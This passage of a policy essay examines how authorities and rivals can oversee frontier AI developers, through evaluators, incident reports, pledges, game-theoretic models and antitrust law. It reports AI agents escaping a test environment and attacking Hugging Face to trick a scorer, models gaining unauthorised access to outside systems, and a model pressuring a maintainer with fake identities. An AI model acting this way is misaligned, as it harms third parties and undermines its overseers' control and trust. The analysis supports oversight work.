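Developers don't disclose much of what an inspector would want to see. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. Their training methods are trade secrets. The pace of research is also becoming harder to judge from outside, because AI now does part of the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses frontier models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly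 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason, so an authority that only counted chips would have missed the change.

### Company reports and government tests

The cheapest source of information is the developer itself. Anthropic, for example, writes regular reports on the risks of its models, pays for the work and decides what the public version contains. In the public report for August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. A private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR read both versions and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators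 implied a factor of 1.97.

Chan and Huamani reported METR's conclusion that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) expected its earlier review of the company's February report to lead Anthropic to revise the public text. Self-reports are more useful when an outsider can check them against the underlying evidence, but they still can't include what the company has failed to notice.

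Governments can also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before their release, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it avoids the conflict of interest of an auditor whose clients pay its fees. But the minister cites "strong relationships" with developers and mentions no powers over them, and an institute that depends on developers' goodwill will probably be careful about publishing what they regard as secret.

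These tests show what a nearly finished model can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave differently from usual. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Even so, the events of last July, described below, make the first point hard to dispute.

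### Evaluators inside the company

An outside audit can examine those procedures. The White House accord of September calls for companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess whether it works, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of this is legally required. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

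How much an auditor learns depends on the terms of the audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

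Embedded evaluators are meant to see more because they stay at the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September, citing banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators are to check on the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them.

The arrangement began a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can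 still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The fullest evidence of what such access can achieve comes from a study that METR began in August, before Amodei's commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

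The main estimate, that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate from benchmarks alone was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and worked from records and conversations.

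Outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had, however, secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

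Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a plan for METR to examine how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This division is close to what an authority most needs to know, because in Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab decides whether to race or hold back by choosing the share of computing power that goes to capability research. METR's public report shows how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how much of its effort goes to safety.

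The comparison with banks therefore overstates METR's power. A bank supervisor works for a government agency that can demand records and order changes, and METR can do neither. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to those they assess, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR is candid about much of this. It disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

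SE Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published anything from the arrangement. METR has since publicly contradicted its host on a matter embarrassing to a company preparing to sell shares, which counts against the charge that its role is merely ornamental. But the check depends on the company's permission, so it may fail when the stakes are highest. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

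Governments are now finding that they, too, lack inside access. On 27 November the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company's head in Britain declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), which conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that commercial secrets might justify not publishing the evidence, but argued that they did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

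Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it worries that rivals will learn how to go faster, but a confidential reading by people who don't build AI poses little risk of that unless the material leaks. Leaks are a real danger, though, and each additional reader adds to it. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

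### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a set of cybersecurity problems, some perhaps impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI later described as a research prototype that it did not intend to release.

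The dates below come mostly from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents carry out the main part of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects its own data |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
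| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The victim gave the first public warning. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, so the company might have found out anyway. But for several days it could not have reported the incident to any authority, however strict the law, because it did not know that its agents were the attackers. A reporting requirement therefore only works if companies are also required to look for incidents.

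OpenAI went public within a day of finding out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Rivals and the public waited another five weeks for the full account. At the end of July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

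Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI chose that period, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

Even this short investigation changed the explanation for the break-in. In July, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood found that by then the agents could already produce answers that looked right, and that they broke in to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers. The difference matters to any developer trying to prevent another break-in, because better protection of the solutions would not have removed the reason for this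 one. OpenAI's published report omits the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

The incident was one of several. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Government testing can go wrong too. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's disclosure, reported that a Claude model used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

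These disclosures give an authority a biased sample, in which companies that look hard for incidents and admit to them seem more dangerous than companies that do neither. METR has proposed that every developer keep a systematic log of incidents and that independent investigators examine the most serious ones. In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

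A legal duty to report incidents would need carefully set penalties. If a company expects a fine of 2 for an incident it reports, and the authority discovers one in four concealed incidents, the fine for concealment must exceed 8 to make reporting cheaper. Aviation regulators have often addressed this problem by treating prompt, honest reports leniently. Leniency somewhat weakens deterrence but gives an authority information it could not otherwise get, which seems worthwhile while nobody knows how common these incidents are.

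### Employees who speak up

Companies choose what to report and mostly choose what evaluators see, but they have less control over what their employees know. A whistleblower can reveal a cancelled test or a misleading report at almost no expense to the authority, but often loses a job and sometimes shares or a career. Protecting whistleblowers means forbidding retaliation, overriding secrecy agreements for reports about safety, and providing an official who is allowed to receive confidential material. Without such an official, an employee can only stay silent or go to the press, which may expose trade secrets along with the warning.

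The chance that somebody reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 64 per cent if 50 people know, but 10 per cent if five do. Better protection for those who report helps most, proportionally, when few people know. If it raised each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report from five people would rise to 41 per cent.

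July's statement on pacing showed that many employees at the companies worry about safety. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may know what any one project is doing, so an authority cannot rely on employees indefinitely to make up for weak inspections. Employees also cannot report what nobody at the company has noticed, such as the first days of the attack on Hugging Face.

### What should rivals be told?

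An authority that finds out what developers are doing must decide whom to tell. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a technology race, teams that know one another's capabilities are usually more likely to cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the slightest advantage is certain to win.

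Their model has two competitors, which trade safety against performance as in the earlier model. Better performance makes a competitor more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much better performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is infinite, the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

In a common formula of this type, a competitor that leads by *L* has odds of winning of exp(*mL*) to 1, where *m* is decisiveness. The table shows how many percentage points a competitor's chance of winning rises when it cuts safety enough to improve its performance by 0.1 and its rival does nothing.

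| Decisiveness, *m* | Rivals are level | It is ahead by 0.5 | It is behind by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When *m* is 10, a competitor that discovers it is level with its rival has a strong reason to cut corners, while one that is far ahead or far behind has almost none. Publishing capabilities therefore makes rivals more careful if they learn they are far apart, and less careful if they learn they are close. Emery and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer than leaving each side to guess, because a competitor that doesn't know where it stands may take risks even when its rival is far ahead or far behind. They cite the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because the US government did not know how far Germany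 had got.

It is hard to say whether frontier AI is such a race. Latecomers have often been able to copy the leader, which makes small leads less decisive. But if AI speeds up the building of better AI, a small lead could grow into a large one, and METR's findings suggest this has become more plausible. In that case, announcing that two developers are nearly tied could be dangerous, although it might have been harmless a few years ago.

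Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the danger depends on the loser's precautions, the riskier the race becomes. Competitors that are behind tend to cut more corners, and each side relies on the other to provide safety. This version seems more realistic, since the attack on Hugging Face came from a prototype that had no prospect of winning any market. It implies that an authority must watch the developers that are behind as well as the leaders. So far, though, the most detailed scrutiny has been at Anthropic, one of the leaders.

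Companies in an assurance game still need to know whether the others are taking care. An authority could therefore tell every developer whether the others are keeping their commitments, while revealing little about who is ahead and nothing about how they got there. This requires someone who can see all the information and whom the developers trust to keep most of it secret. Even then, it is hard to share evidence of care without revealing something about the race. For example, the amount of computing power a company uses for safety is evidence of care, but a rival that knows the company's total can subtract the safety figure and learn how hard the company is racing.

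## Can developers keep promises to one another without a state?

If each developer knew whether the others were taking care, they might be able to enforce an agreement themselves. Even if words alone are too weak to bind anyone, as Hobbes thought, people who expect to deal with each other again often keep their promises, because they would lose future cooperation by breaking them. Developers seem well placed to do the same because there are only a few of them, they watch one another closely, and they expect to release many more models.

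### The value of the next round

Suppose A and B play the original two-company game, the prisoner's dilemma, over and over. Each takes care until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. While both take care, each gets 3 a round. A company that breaks the agreement gets 4 in that round and 1 in each later round.

Let *δ* be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because companies are impatient and because the race may end first. Taking care in every round is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and rushing is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so taking care is worth more when *δ* is above one third. A company that values the future even moderately will therefore keep its word without anyone having to fine it.

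The condition is harder to meet the longer a breach goes unnoticed. If a company can rush for *k* rounds before its rival finds out, being careful is in its interest only when *δᵏ* is above one third. If each round lasts a month and *δ* is 0.9, the agreement holds with a delay of up to ten months. If *δ* is 0.7, because the race may soon be over, it holds only with a delay of up to three months. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the pace of one company that was helping it, so a delay of several months is quite plausible.

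An agreement is even harder to sustain if both companies know which round is the last, because neither has anything to lose by rushing in it. Good behaviour in the round before then earns no reward, so they rush in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real developers don't know which model will be the last that matters, and this uncertainty helps to sustain an agreement.

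But a developer may expect to bring about the ending itself. Suppose a company that rushes has a probability *w* of getting so far ahead that its rival can never punish it, in which case it gets 4 in every later round. Care is then the better choice only when *δ* is above 1/(3(1 − *w*)). If *w* is one half, *δ* must exceed two thirds. If *w* is more than two thirds, rushing is the better choice however patient the company is. Such a company reasons like Hobbes's Foole, who breaks his word once doing so will free him from needing anyone's trust. In RAND's model of two countries, restraint likewise becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

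Retaliation is also a poorly targeted punishment, because B can punish A only by rushing, which makes a disaster more likely for everybody, including any third company that has kept its word. If five developers follow the rule, one breach makes the other four rush. A more forgiving rule, such as copying the rival's last move, allows cooperation to resume, but retaliating still raises the risk of disaster.

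### How farmers share water

Communities that manage without a state usually find punishments that hurt only the offender. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared water, pasture or fish for generations with others that had failed to. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from grazing more cows on the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of each fine. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers take turns drawing canal water, so the farmer who is waiting has good reason to watch the one who is irrigating.

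Ostrom drew eight principles from the arrangements that lasted. AI developers share a limited margin of safety, much as herders share a pasture, and each developer reduces it by rushing.

| Ostrom's principle | AI developers at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Few developers are at the frontier, but newcomers can join, and Chinese companies are outside the American pacts |
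| Rules that suit local conditions | Leaders and laggards make the same pledges, though they face different temptations |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Outside evaluators have begun work, on terms each company sets |
| Penalties that start small and grow | None |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None |
| A government that lets users organise | Uncertain, since antitrust law may forbid some agreements |
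| Several tiers of organisation for large systems | Company boards and a national pact, but no working international tier |

The lack of penalties matters most. Ostrom found that a first offender in a long-lasting commons often paid only a small fine, which reminded him of the rule and assured the others that somebody was watching. If a developer breaks a promise, the others can complain publicly or return to racing, but they have no penalty in between.

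Developers could get better at monitoring one another. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, suggested in the summer of 2026 that competitors should have a week or two to review each other's new models. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that competitors "have an incentive to keep the others honest". The Valencian farmers rely on the same incentive. But a rival reviewer would also gain from exaggerating a fault to delay the launch, and Valencia has a water court to settle such disputes.

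Farming differs from AI in ways that make cooperation easier. Farmers who take too much water mostly harm one another, and they learn from a bad season to tighten the rules. A dangerous model could harm millions of people who had no say in the agreement, and the first disaster might be too large to learn from. Ostrom's oldest communities had also kept much the same members and methods for centuries, while frontier developers change their methods every few months.

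### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. These included letting outsiders test their models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and five others then made similar promises. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

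*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

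A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so publicly would also score zero, so the study measures openness as much as conduct. But openness and conduct are hard to separate in building trust between rivals. If others can't see a company keeping its promise, the promise does little to raise *p*, the probability they assign to the company taking care.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the first pledges. It is a coordinating institution through which members develop safety practices and, since 2025, share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It cannot punish a member that falls short.

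The next pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. In a statement on that summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the frameworks.

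Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from not doing what some competitor already did. Most frameworks left out the parts of the Seoul promise that would be hardest for a company to keep. They set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify what capabilities would make the company pause.

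It is also hard to tell when somebody has broken a vague promise. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them and had at first released the model only as an experiment. No body had the authority to decide whether Google had broken its word, whereas in Valencia a court would have ruled within days.

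### Promises a company can rewrite

Developers can change the promises they make in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic followed the same reasoning in 2026 when it retreated from its promise to act regardless of competitors.

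According to the theory, companies should make their promises conditional, though these changes are easy to condemn. In an assurance game, a company that takes care regardless of what its rivals do leaves itself exposed and gives them no reason to reciprocate. But each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met. If two companies both reserve the right to relax their standards when the other does, a mistaken belief about one launch can lead both to do so, even though neither wanted to.

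Even a precise promise can fail if outsiders have no way to check it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team doing this research. Former employees and others told Fortune that the team had never received close to that share. Outsiders still cannot verify their account from public information.

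### Lessons from the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record, with better data. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's early years.

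*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with chemical companies outside the association from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, adjusted for toxicity and for the size and type of each factory. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the association. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did.

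A company that wants to look responsible without spending much has good reason to join a pact that has no penalties. If outsiders can't tell it from the sincere members, it shares their reputation without making the same effort. The sincere members then gain less from their efforts and have less reason to continue. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

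Later research found mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent.

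A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes headlines, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If AI is similar, voluntary pacts should do more to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrass a developer, than to slow the research race, whose dangers fall mostly on others. Emissions were also easier to study because the law required every factory to report them, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI developers.

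### The call to slow down

In the essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might attempt. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

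The essay proposes three steps to slow progress without halting it: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and talks with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the heads of rival companies answered the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and an interview released that day reported that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed working through.

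Of these replies, only Altman's involved a visible sacrifice, because postponing a share sale means giving up money and publicity. A company that plans to rush can praise restraint without giving anything up. But even Altman's sacrifice was limited, since by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

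Others refused. Huamani reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said each company should make its own technology safe and already had the incentive to do so. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces were enough and saw no need for new laws. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to letting a handful of companies control it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their appeal was just an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. But failing to slow down would not prove the appeal insincere, because in both versions of the two-company game, a company that expects its rival to rush does better to rush too, however much it would prefer an agreement.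 With Zuckerberg publicly opposed to a coordinated slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to expect rivals to rush. METR estimated that in October, a month after the essay, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, he complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His main reason was competition with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The next day, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). The second step of Amodei's plan needed the government's support, and it had lost its most important backer before anyone had worked out the details.

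### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The government instead offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Its four layers are monitoring, internal checks, an outside audit and oversight by a board committee. According to Mascellino, the monitoring is to run through training and deployment and cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as any unintended access to other systems.

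The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The measures have no legal force for now, although according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could sign because the accord does not call for one. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported.

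The government followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the force was telling developers to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

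The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
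| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Dates make a promise easier to check. If a company hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day, its rivals and the public will know that it has broken its word. In the dispute over Gemini, it was never clear whether anyone had broken a promise. But a company can meet every deadline without making a model any safer. The companies promise only to aim for the board meeting, and they have set no deadline for an auditor to finish.

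They can also choose undemanding auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. As under Responsible Care, a careless company could earn the same credit as a careful one, in this case by choosing a less rigorous assessment.

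Unlike the chemical programme at first, the accord has a government body that asks the companies about their progress. Voluntary rules tend to work better when an industry fears that the alternative is a law. The White House's account of the December meeting, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes what companies agreed to do but mentions no consequence for failing. A president who says that companies should police themselves also makes the threat of a law less convincing, although Congress could still pass one.

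### A race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can reward care as well as speed, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

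In the two-company game, pressure from staff and customers can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if it lowers the payoff for rushing alone by more than the 1 a company would otherwise gain. It would not help once both companies were rushing, because dissatisfied staff and customers would have no careful rival to move to.

There is some evidence that good practices spread. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators soon after Amodei did. But developers also followed one another in weakening their frameworks. Recruits and customers can respond only to what they see, so their pressure favours visible practices over hidden ones, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety.

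Amodei also admits that a company can do more to raise the others' standards if it leads the field, but that staying ahead makes the whole field move faster. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy. Outsiders can't confirm that vindication, because nobody knows how fast or how carefully the other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

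Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own oversight. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government requires their presence and can impose severe fines. Evaluators at an AI company would work beside people who earn far more than they do, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid enormous debts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

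The comparison is apt, but it also counts against relying on a legal mandate alone. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. Enron chose the firm and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for services other than the audit. A company that hires its own safety auditor under the White House accord creates the same conflict of interest, and requiring the audit by law would not remove it. METR avoids this conflict because it takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though better-paid jobs can still tempt its staff.

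Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself also needs qualifying. In the September essay, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. In November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Amodei still believes in the race to the top, but no longer expects it to be enough.

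## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Until governments limit the speed of AI development, companies that want to slow down together have to agree to do so themselves. In the United States, such an agreement may be illegal because antitrust law, called competition law elsewhere, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition.

Governments usually want competitors to be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Two petrol stations in the same town would both earn more if they both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, which benefits drivers. The law forbids cartels because they let competitors escape this dilemma. A pact among AI developers to take care has the same structure, since each company gives up a chance to gain at the others' expense. But a race to build dangerous technology may harm the public, while a price war benefits it. American courts are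 reluctant to consider that difference.

### Why a delay can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, because such agreements nearly always harm customers. This usually includes agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff still has to prove that the agreement existed, but the companies cannot defend it by showing that they meant well.

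Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could build alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

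An agreed delay may count as a limit on output because improvement is part of what AI companies sell. Suppose four developers that would each release a new model every six months agree to release one a year instead. A subscriber who pays $20 a month would then pay the same for an older model, which is much like a price rise. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that even a joint decision to give only trusted partners early access to new models could resemble a limit on output.

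The developers would answer that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, and that judges could not exempt a trade because competition in it seemed dangerous.

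The case for pacing AI rests on almost the same claim the engineers made, that rivalry makes companies skimp on safety. The claim is better for AI because a delay for testing addresses the danger directly, while a ban on discussing fees does not. But under the rule of reason, a court considers only how an agreement affects competition, so it might never consider this difference.

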